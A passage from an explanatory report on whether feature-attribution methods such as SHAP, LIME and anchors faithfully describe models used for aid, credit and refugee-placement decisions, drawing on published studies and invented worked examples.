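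Under the original model, with the four types of household equally common in the register, the agency's letters might give "poor roof" as the reason to every household that gets aid, and "few dependants" to refused households with poor roofs. The "poor roof" letter would have a consistency of 100%, because everyone who receives it gets aid, but a sufficiency of only 50%, because half the households with poor roofs are refused aid. A refused applicant with a poor roof would see the problem if she compared letters with a neighbour who got aid.

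For anchors, this sufficiency is the same as precision. SHAP has perfect consistency because its values add up to the difference between a case's score and a fixed starting score, so two cases with identical values must have identical scores. This guarantee is weak, because a method that divided the same difference among the features at random would also have it.

Checking these measures on real cases requires explanations that repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish a perfectly faithful system from one whose consistency and sufficiency are 50%. Unrounded SHAP values are nearly always unique. For gradient-boosted trees trained on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, the estimated consistency of the unrounded values was 0.02, although the true figure is 1. Keeping only the sign of each value raised the estimate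 to 0.68, and keeping only the feature ranking raised it to 0.15. These estimates are hard to compare because they depend on both how much information is lost in simplifying and how often the simplified explanations repeat.

The results also depend on who is in the data. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult data into two populations with different shares of high earners, anchors were the most consistent of four methods in one population (0.93) and SHAP was the most consistent in the other (0.89). An agency that tests its explanations on one region's register would have to repeat the test before using them in another region.

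### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no features that gives a case 20 points when all four are present. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, depending on the feature. They compare three sets of attributions and treat each explanation as naming the two features with the highest values.

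| Attributions | Features named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one test. The attributions 12, 3, 2, 1 exactly match the effect of removing each feature on its own, but they rank last on the other two tests because the features they name are worth only 1 point by themselves. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score. The numbers are invented, so the example shows that such reversals can happen but not how often they do.

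To find where the tests part ways, Shanklin and colleagues write each one as

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr].$$

The tester chooses a set of comparisons $\nu$ between the real case and altered ones, a rule $\ell$ for assessing the model's response to each comparison $\omega$, and a method $\mathcal{A}$ for combining the assessments into one number. Different versions of these three choices reproduce eight published criteria, and each reproduction ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

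| Criterion | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | changes drawn from a chosen distribution | predicted change close to actual change | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features, all of one size, reset to a baseline | larger summed attributions go with larger drops | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | named features removed | a large drop in score | one comparison |
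| Area over the perturbation curve | top-ranked features disturbed, a few more each time | a large drop in score | average |
| Prediction gap on important features | noise added to top-ranked features | a large change in either direction | average |
| Sufficiency | only the named features kept | a score that stays high | one comparison |
| Insertion | features restored in order of rank | a high score early on | average |
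| Prediction gap on unimportant features | noise added to the other features | little change | average |

The reversals above remain even when every figure is exact, because the tests measure different quantities. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "be faithful" is an incomplete instruction. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate. A list that contains "poor roof" could mean that the score depends on the roof, or that the roof is enough to produce it. A set of attributions could be a prediction of what happens when a feature changes, a ranking of the features, or a way of picking the top few. The explanation doesn't specify which meaning is intended, so the people who use it have to decide.

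This argument works best within the limits that Shanklin and colleagues set. Their framework admits only tests that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, so the tests all share that standard of accuracy. Somebody who thinks a faithful explanation must trace the model's internal calculation would disagree about more than the three choices. The field is no more settled outside these limits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, much as DeYoung and colleagues described its measurement in 2019. For allocation decisions, though, a test based on scores covers most of what people want to know. An applicant wants to know how the facts about her household affect her score, and has little use for a list of the branches her case followed.

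### What "the roof contributed 0.3" means

The 0.3 that SHAP assigns to the roof is a valid share of the gap between the household's score and the reference household's score. But a caseworker who hears that the family has repaired its roof might subtract 0.3 from the score of 0.8 and expect 0.5, which is still above the cut-off of 0.4. The model would actually score the household at 0.3, so the family would lose its aid.

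The mistake is to read an attribution as a counterfactual. SHAP credits half of the joint effect of 0.4 to the roof, but repairing the roof removes all of it. A reader cannot tell this from the SHAP values, because models that behave quite differently can produce the same ones. The table compares the original model with the one that needs only one hardship and with a third, in which each hardship adds 0.3. All three models give this household 0.8 and the reference household 0.2, and SHAP gives each hardship 0.3 in every case.

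| Model | SHAP value of the roof | Score with a sound roof | Aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| each hardship adds 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | yes |
| most of the effect needs both hardships (the original model) | 0.3 | 0.3 | no |
| either hardship is enough | 0.3 | 0.8 | yes |

The caseworker's subtraction is right only for the model without interactions. Gradient-boosted trees can contain many interactions, so staff who see only SHAP values can't tell whether changing one feature will have a smaller or larger effect than its SHAP value suggests.

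### The Wells Fargo procedure

American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, so banks have had to decide what such a reason means. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure developed at Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The bank picks a reference profile that its model would approve and compares its predicted risk, in log-odds, with the refused applicant's. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference among the model's features. Closely related features, such as two counts of recent credit inquiries, are grouped and receive one joint value. The groups with the largest values become the reasons.

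Nair and colleagues demonstrate this on simulated data, with a rule that refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeds 25%. One applicant has a predicted chance of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference profile, which is set at the 75th percentile of each feature. They attribute 59% of the difference to the age of the applicant's credit record and 36% to credit inquiries, so these are the two reasons given for the refusal.

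Shanklin and colleagues work out which test of faithfulness this procedure would pass by design. Let $N$ be a notice that names $k$ groups of features. The tester repeatedly resets a random set of groups $D$ to the reference values, using the Shapley weights $\kappa$, and records how far the log-odds $s$ fall. The notice's score is

$$\text{Faith}(N) = \operatorname{Corr}_{D \sim \kappa}\Bigl(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\; \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\Bigr),$$

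which is high if risk tends to fall further when $D$ includes more of the named groups. They prove that this ranks notices of equal length exactly as their average Shapley value does. The bank's procedure therefore always picks the best notice by this test, and what remains is to justify the test.

They find good grounds for choosing a reference close to the cut-off for approval, because a refusal notice should explain why the applicant was refused and help her see where she fell short. The official interpretation of the lending rules mentions comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, though it equally allows comparison with all applicants. The procedure permits a reference near the cut-off, but the published illustration uses one far from it. In log-odds, the applicant at 29.4% was 3.24 above the reference and only 0.22 above the cut-off. About 93% of the difference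 the bank explained was therefore irrelevant to whether she passed.

How explanations should treat interactions between features remains an open question. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice listing the two largest contributions names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower her log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named reasons. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

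Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail where either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one would change nothing, so neither would appear on the notice. Splitting the joint effect at least avoids counting it twice. Shanklin and colleagues find arguments for both approaches and no rule for choosing between them. They examine only the choice of comparisons in detail and leave the assessment and aggregation for later work.

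Even the better-supported choice leaves a lot undecided, because many different applicants are near the cut-off. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov (2026) tested this on simulated credit records. They compared each refused applicant with 50 approved ones just inside the cut-off, chosen either at random or because the model's trees treated them most like the applicant. Switching between these groups changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, with the comparison group unchanged, changed it for only about 7%.

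One applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her credit limit. The randomly chosen group also used 53% on average, so credit use contributed almost nothing to her explanation and late payments were the leading reason. Everyone in the more similar group also had late payments, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so credit use became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because her explanation changed by an unusually large amount, but the 32% figure covers all the refused applicants they sampled.

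### What an aid agency would have to specify

An aid agency would need to decide what its staff may conclude from an explanation before it could test whether that conclusion is true. For example, if caseworkers use explanations to choose which entries to check on a home visit, they need to know how much the score would change if an entry were wrong. To test whether an explanation predicts this correctly, the agency would change one entry at a time to another value that the household could realistically have. Entries that depend on each other, such as the number of children and household size, would have to change together.

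The agency would also have to decide which errors matter. An explanation that is off by 0.05 may be harmless for a household far above the cut-off but cause one near it to lose its aid. When the purpose is to choose what to check, a sensible rule is to count a prediction as correct if it puts the household on the same side of the cut-off as the model does. If few households were close to the cut-off, an average over the whole register would consist mostly of easy cases. The agency should therefore report the share of correct predictions for households near the cut-off, separately for each region or group in which the explanations might work less well.

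By this test, SHAP's value of 0.3 for the invented household's roof fails, because it predicts a score of 0.5 where the model gives 0.3. The one-at-a-time effect of 0.5 passes. If the agency's auditors instead wanted a breakdown that adds up to the difference from a reference household, SHAP would pass and the one-at-a-time effects would fail. The agency should fix these choices before seeing any results, since a supplier who can choose the comparisons can pick ones its own method is bound to pass.

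## How well do these explanations match the model in a single case?

An explanation can mislead a caseworker because the program calculated it badly, for instance from too few altered copies of the household or from households that could not exist. More computing time and more careful programming reduce these errors. An explanation can also mislead even when every number in it is exact, because the numbers measure something other than what the caseworker wants to know. The main mathematical objections to Shapley values apply even when the values are calculated exactly, so faster computers do not resolve them.

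### The impossibility theorem

Suppose a model scores households by size alone. Shapley values must add up to the gap between a household's score and the average score, so the value for household size equals that gap. If a family of five scores 0.5 and the average over the register is also 0.5, the value is zero. The model might give a family of six 0.7, 0.3 or the same 0.5, as long as the scores for other sizes keep the average at 0.5. A caseworker who sees the zero can't tell whether a newborn would raise the family's score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

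Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024). Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if it were the only feature. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the real one.

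The theorem imagines a user who sees only the attributions and wants to tell two kinds of model apart. In one kind, a slightly higher value of some feature raises this applicant's score, and in the other it lowers the score. The user may apply any rule to the attributions. Let $a$ be the rule's chance of being right about a model of the "raises" kind, taking whichever such model the rule handles worst, and let $b$ be the same for the "lowers" kind. Then

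$$a + b \leq 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives $a = b = 0.5$, and always answering "raises" gives $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. "No better than random guessing" therefore refers to what the user can rely on across all the models she might be facing. It doesn't mean that SHAP gets the direction wrong for half of all applicants. For a particular model it may get the direction right every time, but she couldn't tell from the attributions alone that she has such a model.

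The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the reference cases include values outside the neighbourhood she is asking about. The second is that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with a simple bent line further away. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second assumption. Boosted trees do not strictly meet it, because their scores move in steps, but the household-size example also works with steps. Bilodeau and colleagues add that the same proof would work for features with more than a few separate values. A yes-or-no feature has no neighbourhood, but attributions can mislead there too. For example, SHAP gave the roof 0.3 under three invented models that responded quite differently to a repair.

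A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They took the family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, drew $a$ from a normal distribution and explained the case $x = 1$. For a range of reference distributions, the attribution and the model's slope had opposite signs in 25% to 50% of the models.

They then trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, one of them on credit approval, and explained 20 cases per dataset. They moved each numerical feature up and down by up to 10% of its range, then checked whether the attribution predicted which direction gave the higher score and whether it identified the features to which the score was most sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and plain slopes did much better on some of the tabular tasks but failed on others, and there was no way to tell in advance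 which tasks they would fail on. These results apply only partly to aid models, because Bilodeau and colleagues estimated their SHAP values from samples, which adds noise, and tested no boosted trees.

Explanations can sometimes be used to predict how the model's output would change if a feature changed. In a linear model, SHAP gives feature $j$ the value $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, so anyone who knows the household's value $x_j$ and the average $\bar{x}_j$ can work out the weight $w_j$ and predict the effect of any change in that feature. For very small changes, the slope of the model gives the right answer, though the slope of a tree model is zero everywhere between its steps.

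The most general remedy is to run the model on the change in question. Suppose the score never moves by more than $L$ per unit of the feature, and the user wants to know whether any change of up to $\delta$ moves it by at least $\varepsilon$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ random trials detect such an effect with a probability of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

or better, and never report one that is absent. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials are enough for 92%. The cost rises steeply when features change together: for ten features, the same question takes about 20,000 trials.

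Tree models are easier to check because, with everything else fixed, the score can change only where a feature crosses one of the thresholds in the trees. A model of the largest size tried for Novissi has 1,900 thresholds in all, so 1,901 runs would be enough to show exactly how a subscriber's score depends on any one feature.

### Features that cannot change the score

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, criticize Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at the applicant's values guarantees the result, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed. Any other feature is irrelevant, and they argue that it should get a score of zero.

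*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with only two features. The scores here are from the paper, but the household labels are invented.

| Lives in a camp | Roof | Score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | poor | 1 |
| yes | sound | 1 |
| no | poor | 1.5 |
| no | sound | −0.5 |

One household lives in a camp and has a poor roof. Living in the camp fixes its score at 1, whatever the state of its roof. If the four combinations of camp residence and roof quality are equally common, the average score is 0.75. Adding camp residence first raises the expected score from 0.75 to 1, while adding it after the roof lowers the expected score from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel out, so SHAP assigns 0 to camp residence and 0.25 to the roof. A caseworker who used these values to plan a home visit would inspect the roof, which cannot change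 the score, and would not check whether the family lives in the camp.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes such results to the averages in the calculation, which include cases that have little to do with the one being explained. In the example, the −0.5 is the model's output for households that differ from this one in both respects. If the model gave those households 0.5 instead, the camp's value would fall from zero to −0.125, even though nothing about this household or its closest neighbours had changed.

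Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 possible yes-or-no rules with four yes-or-no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature was ranked above a relevant one in at least one of the 16 possible cases. Their totals imply that this happened in about 10% of individual cases. For decision trees trained on six small benchmark datasets, the share of such cases ranged from 3% to 59%. Unlike in the camp example, no relevant feature in those trees received a value of exactly zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misleading rankings exist for any number of yes-or-no features, and Létoffé and colleagues describe others in models whose scores vary smoothly.

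A defender of SHAP can reply that relevance is the wrong standard. A Shapley value is a share of the gap between this household and the reference, and the zero is a correct share. A different reference would also have given the caseworker what she needed. If the program compares the household with one outside the camp whose roof is equally poor, the camp gets −0.5 and the roof gets zero. Relevance also has a weakness, because it treats every combination of features as possible. A ten-year-old with a degree counts as much as any real applicant in the test of whether schooling is relevant.

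These replies are fair, but they don't justify the usual reading of a SHAP chart, that a longer bar means the feature matters more to this decision. Létoffé and colleagues also quote the defence that SHAP has contributed to discoveries published in leading journals, and answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. An applicant usually has only the explanation, and so can't check it by other means as a scientist can check a suggested discovery.

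*Towards trustable SHAP scores* proposes a repair. The 2024 version lists properties that a sound score should have, including a value of zero for irrelevant features and only for those. The corrected score keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the average output with

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the features in } S \text{ guarantee the result,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the camp now gets 1 and the roof gets 0. The 2025 conference version also cites alternatives from other teams, including one that uses measures of voting power.

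After the repair, the scores always add up to 1, so they no longer show how many points or dollars a feature is worth. They also cannot distinguish a rule that requires two hardships from one that requires either. For a household with many dependants and a poor roof, each hardship gets 0.5 under both rules. But if the family fixed the roof, it would lose its aid only under the rule that requires both hardships.

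### The choice of reference

When the reference household has many dependants and a sound roof ($D = 1$, $R = 0$), the explanation attributes the whole difference of 0.5 to the invented household's roof and none to its dependants, although the household would lose its aid without them.

More often, the reference is a whole register. Let $p_D$ be the share of households with many dependants and $p_R$ the share with poor roofs, and suppose that the two are independent. The Shapley values for this household then work out as

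$$\phi_R = (1 - p_R)(0.3 + 0.2\,p_D), \qquad \phi_D = (1 - p_D)(0.3 + 0.2\,p_R).$$

The more common a hardship is in a district, the smaller its value in the explanation. In a district where 60% of households have a poor roof and 40% have many dependants, the roof gets 0.15 and the dependants get 0.25. If those percentages are swapped, the roof gets 0.25 and the dependants get 0.15. The leading reason changes from the dependants to the roof, even though the model, the household and its score are the same.

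An agency with an old register may not know these shares. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) proposes reporting an interval that contains every value the score could take, given what the agency knows. If both shares are between 40% and 60%, both hardships get an interval of 0.15 to 0.25, so an explanation should not rank one above the other. The method assumes that features are independent, which is rarely true of household data. It also covers only uncertainty about who is in the reference population. Sudjianto and Burakov knew both of their comparison groups exactly, and switching between them still changed many of the leading reasons.

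### Household surveys and impossible households

Carrillo and colleagues give a rare account of a team that had to make these methods work on poverty data. To estimate income per person, they started with linear regressions and single decision trees, then tried random forests and gradient boosting. Gradient boosting was the most accurate, and they describe its lead over every interpretable model as substantial but give no figure. One team member had earlier found that programs using machine learning could reach nearly a million more poor people in two countries without extra spending. The team therefore kept the boosted model and looked for a way to explain it, both to households that were not selected and to social workers who knew things about a family that the survey did not cover. They wanted a method that needs only the model's outputs, so that they could reuse it in other countries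 with other models.

They rated 14 existing methods on three problems. Some methods produce unlikely or impossible households. Some don't compare the household with any group that a social worker would find meaningful. Some explain the recommendation using inputs that make no sense to a person, such as the logarithm of an amount.

| Methods | Impossible households | No useful comparison | Unreadable inputs |
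|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, anchors and six others | high | high | high |
| Shapley values and two others | moderate | high | high |
| counterfactuals, prototypes | high | low | moderate |
| counterfactuals with a reliability check | moderate | low | moderate |

The team gave specific reasons for its ratings, which are judgements and not measurements. Survey questions depend on each other. Children skip the questions about work, for example, so a program that changes only a working adult's age to ten creates a record of a child with a job. Data preparation adds more dependencies. Programmers typically turn a question about roof material into a separate yes-or-no column for each material, so a program that alters one column at a time can create a house with two roof materials or none. The model was not trained on such households, so its scores for them are unreliable, and the explanation is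 built from those scores. Shapley values got a better rating because one version takes all its replacement values from a single real household. Those values are consistent with each other, but they may still conflict with the ones left unchanged.

The team describe a full solution for the dependencies that come from data preparation, which is to alter the original survey answers and then prepare the data again. Ordinary correlations have no such solution, so the team divided people into eight subsets, by four age groups and by whether they worked in the formal economy. When the program altered one entry, it checked which subset the altered person now belonged to and redrew the closely related entries from people in that subset. The team also weighted pairs of altered entries by how common they are, so a household with ten members and one bedroom received little weight, and drew new values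 from poor households, which supplied the missing comparison.

The effects were averaged within groups of features, such as assets or occupation, to make the result readable. The platform can then show, for example, that a household's assets suggest a higher income than the assets of 95% of poor households do.

Carrillo and colleagues report that their changes drastically reduced the number of impossible households. They don't report how often the finished explanations predict the model's response, and two of the fixes make that harder to judge. When the program changes a graduate's age to ten, it now changes her schooling as well, so part of the effect attributed to "age" comes from schooling. Averaging within groups can also cancel effects. If owning a car adds $40 to the estimate and lacking a refrigerator subtracts $40, their average is zero, and "assets" appears not to matter.

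A program that avoids impossible households by accounting for correlations can assign importance to features the model never uses. Bilodeau and colleagues note this problem from earlier research, and it happened with the ceiling in the invented register. An agency that wants to know what the model does with a file should worry more about this error, because it would lead a caseworker to check an entry that has no effect.

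### Sampling noise

Methods that rely on random copies of a case can give a different answer each time they run. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), sampling adds large variance to estimated Shapley values. The book also cites work in which small changes to the case changed SHAP's attributions considerably. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software with exact Shapley values on 3,200 cases from small decision trees. SHAP put the features in exactly the right order in 113 cases, or 3.5%. This is a strict test, since swapping two nearly equal features is enough to fail it. However, in 71% of cases more than four pairs of features were in the wrong order, in models with only six to ten features.

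Slack and colleagues, whose BayesLIME puts a range around each weight, also worked out how many more copies a user needs. After $S$ copies, the additional number is about

$$G = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar{\pi}\,(W/z)^2} - S,$$

where $s^2$ is the squared error of the weighted sum so far, $\bar{\pi}$ is the average weight of a copy, $W$ is the width the user asks for, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. They also developed a way to pick the copies about which the explanation is least certain, which reached a given precision up to twice as fast as random copies. On average, their explanations were 53% more stable than those of LIME and SHAP.

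Such a range leaves out how far the explanation is from the model's scores, as the invented household shows. When all copies count equally, LIME's best fit is $0.1 + 0.3D + 0.3R$, which misses each of the four possible scores by 0.1. With the resulting squared error of 0.01, a user who has made 100 copies and wants a width of 0.02 needs about 280 more. She then knows that both weights are very close to 0.3, but the fit still misses every score by 0.1, and more copies will not change that. Slack and colleagues prove that the uncertainty about the weights shrinks to zero as copies accumulate, while a separate error term settles at the size of the misfit. Software that displays only the ranges around the weights would therefore show the least uncertainty when the remaining error is entirely due to the method.

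### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They objected when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They did not mind different values, since 24 of the 25 considered values from different methods impossible to compare directly.

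The team turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}.$$

Stricter versions count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign or both. The other two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features.

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares six explanation methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on models trained on four datasets. The two tabular datasets were COMPAS, with seven features for 4,937 defendants, and German Credit, with 20 features for 1,000 loan applicants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. Feature agreement, the share of top features that two methods have in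 common, looked better. But it could not fall below 60% for top-five lists, because any two such lists drawn from seven features must share at least three.

Methods disagreed more on German Credit, perhaps because it has more features, and at least as much on neural networks as on the simpler logistic regression. Both patterns are a concern for a model with hundreds of features. Sampling noise explains little of the disagreement, because the team used either enough copies for the explanations to settle or far more than earlier work recommended. But four of the six methods need the model's gradients, so an agency with boosted trees would mainly be choosing between LIME and SHAP.

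In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of COMPAS explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners. The team had picked the pairs to show different levels of agreement, so it is unsurprising that participants saw at least some disagreement in nearly all of them. When Kernel SHAP was one of the two methods in a disagreement, participants chose it two-thirds of the time. In 86% of their answers about how they settled disagreements, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

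LIME and SHAP can give different numbers without either being wrong. LIME's 0.37 for the roof and SHAP's 0.3 are both correct, but LIME's figure describes how the model behaves on similar cases, while SHAP's is the roof's share of the gap between this case's score and the baseline. The two methods can also agree and both be wrong, because LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a weighted sum to altered copies of the case, and an interaction that a weighted sum cannot represent will distort both.

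*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that different explanation methods agree about it. If this training removes interactions between inputs, the explanations should become more faithful as well as more alike. If it only makes the explanations match, staff lose disagreement as a warning sign. The agency would have to test the retrained model's explanations to find out which happened.

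### Tree models and recent benchmarks

For boosted trees, the usual choice for household data, SHAP is easier to defend than much of this criticism suggests. Tree SHAP's exact values contain no sampling noise, so two runs with the same settings give the same answer. An agency can address other errors by choosing a reference near its cut-off, reporting intervals where the population is uncertain, and keeping impossible households out of the calculation. But exact computation does not resolve Huang and Marques-Silva's counterexamples, which are based on exact values.

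In the newest comparison on tabular data, Létoffé and colleagues computed SHAP values and their corrected scores for 50 cases from each of ten datasets. They compared the top five features under each method on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same ranking). The average overlap was between 0.69 and 0.84 for single decision trees and between 0.05 and 0.43 for boosted trees.

They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated. That is too strong for the single trees, although short lists of features overlap more easily. The boosted-tree results are more worrying, but they show that two definitions of importance differ and don't give an error rate for SHAP. The corrected scores for models this complex are also estimates, because the program uses only a sample of cases to check whether a set of features guarantees the result. Neither ranking has been compared here with what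 a caseworker would need to predict.

Average results can also hide differences between groups. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of adding a personal attribute, such as sex or age, to a model. They proved that predictions can stay equally accurate for every group while explanations get better for one group and worse for another. On real tabular data, they found that a personal attribute could affect predictions and explanations differently, and that some groups were too small for any test to show whether they had gained or lost. An agency therefore cannot infer from equal accuracy that men and women get equally faithful explanations, and it may be unable to test whether a small minority does.

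Models with few interactions avoid many of these problems. If a model has no interactions and the SHAP values are computed against a single reference household, a caseworker can subtract the roof's SHAP value in the chart from a household's score to find the score it would get with the reference household's roof. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies to other changes, because a feature's effect can rise over one range of its values and fall over another.

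An agency can check how close its own model comes to this by computing SHAP values against one reference household, then resetting each feature on its own to the reference value and recording how far the score falls. In a model whose interactions involve only pairs of features, the difference between a feature's SHAP value and the fall in score is half the total of that feature's interactions. For the invented household's roof, the SHAP value is 0.3 and the score falls by 0.5, so the difference of 0.2 is half of the joint effect of 0.4. The check takes one extra run of the model per feature, or 857 runs for the smallest Novissi model. Staff can safely subtract a SHAP value from a score to predict the effect of resetting that feature if the two numbers agree for nearly every household. If they differ by enough to move a household across the cut-off, the agency should show the result of the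 actual change instead.

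## Does explaining a prediction explain the allocation?

Two refugee families are waiting for a placement, and two towns each have room for one family. A model has predicted each family's chance of finding work in each town.

| Family | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.20 |

If A goes to North and B to South, their chances of finding work add up to 0.80. If A goes to South and B to North, they add up to 1.05. A program that maximizes the total therefore sends A to South, even though A has a better chance in North than in South, and a better chance in North than B does.

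Suppose a caseworker has perfectly faithful explanations of A's two predictions. They might show that the father's years in food processing raise the family's chance in North more than in South. After reading them, the caseworker would expect the program to recommend North. The recommendation depends on B's chances, which appear nowhere in the explanations. Going to South instead of North costs A 0.10 and would cost B 0.35, so the total is higher if B gets North. A gets it only if

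$$a_N - a_S > b_N - b_S,$$

where $a_N$ is A's chance in North, $b_S$ is B's chance in South, and so on.

Any one of several changes would send A to North. If North had a second place, both families would go there. A would also go to North if B's chance in South were above 0.45, B's chance in North were below 0.30, or A's own chance in North were above 0.85. The same would happen if A's chance in South were below 0.25, and A would then get its better town because it was harder to employ in the other one.

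A feature can also have a large effect on the predictions without affecting the placement. Suppose the mother has a nursing diploma that adds 0.20 to the family's chance in both towns. The diploma could be the longest bar in both SHAP charts, but without it A would still lose only 0.10 by going to South, so the program would make the same recommendation. An agency can correct this by explaining the difference between A's two predictions. If both explanations use the same reference case, a feature's SHAP value for the difference is its value for North minus its value for South, so the diploma gets zero. This explanation would still leave out B's side of the inequality.

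### The price of a place

Agencies rarely see all the families at once. If family A arrives in March and family B in June, the agency has to place A while guessing who will come later. It then needs to know how much employment later arrivals can expect to lose if A takes a particular place.

Ahani and colleagues, whose algorithm is part of the Annie Moore software at the American resettlement agency HIAS, estimate this cost by simulation. The program fills the rest of the year with families drawn at random from the previous six months' cases. It works out their best placement and how much the total would fall if an office had one place fewer. Averaging over several simulations gives a price $p_\ell$ for a place at each office $\ell$. Family $i$ then gets an adjusted score of

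$$u_{i,\ell} - s_i\,p_\ell,$$

where $u_{i,\ell}$ is the number of family members whom the model expects to find work there and $s_i$ is the size of the family. For each batch of arrivals, the program recommends the placements with the highest total adjusted score.

In the two-family example, suppose each family takes up one place. If B is certain to come, placing A in North would lower B's score by 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35, because B would have to go to South. Placing A in South would not affect B, who would go to North anyway. Subtracting these losses gives A an adjusted score of 0.25 in North and 0.50 in South, so A goes to South. But if B turns up in only one of four simulations and nobody comes in the other three, the deduction for North falls to about 0.09. A's adjusted score is then 0.51 in North and 0.50 in South, so A goes to North. A family can therefore miss out on the town where its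 original score is higher because of people who exist only in a simulation.

Ahani and colleagues ran their algorithm on past years in which the government's forecasts had been far too high. Arrivals were 65% of the initially approved capacity in 2017 and 46% in 2018. The algorithm reserved good places for people who never came, which lowered the predicted employment of those who did. HIAS staff can now enter their own forecast, so an accurate explanation of one family's placement may have to include a staff member's estimate of future arrivals.

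The predictions in this system are fairly easy to explain because they come from a LASSO regression, a weighted sum that drops the least useful features. Anyone with the list of weights can see how the model reached a score. But the placement also depends on the prices, which come from hundreds of simulated families.

HIAS staff can override any recommendation. The software's first version showed them each family's employment score at each office, which was enough while the program allocated each batch separately. Once the program accounted for arrivals over the whole year, Ahani and colleagues worried that staff who saw only these scores would fill the best offices too early. In their simulations, a program that didn't account for later arrivals had used up about 80% of the value of the year's places by the time half the refugees had arrived. Explaining only the predictions, even faithfully,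 could therefore have made the overrides worse.

The new version still shows the employment score as a number, but the colour of the family's tile shows the adjusted score. Green means the family gains more than later arrivals lose, and red means the opposite. When an officer picks up a tile, each office changes to the colour the tile would have there, so the officer can look for the alternative with the smallest loss. The colours don't show whom the program is keeping a place for, or whether the forecast behind the adjustment is sensible. When several families in one batch compete for an office's last places, the allocation with the highest total may also put one of them in an office where its adjusted score is not its highest.

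### GeoMatch in the Netherlands

GeoMatch is a placement tool from the Immigration Policy Lab (IPL), a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich. The Dutch reception agency, COA, began a pilot in 2021 to place refugees among the country's 35 labour-market regions. COA aimed to raise employment in the first year by four percentage points, or about a third.

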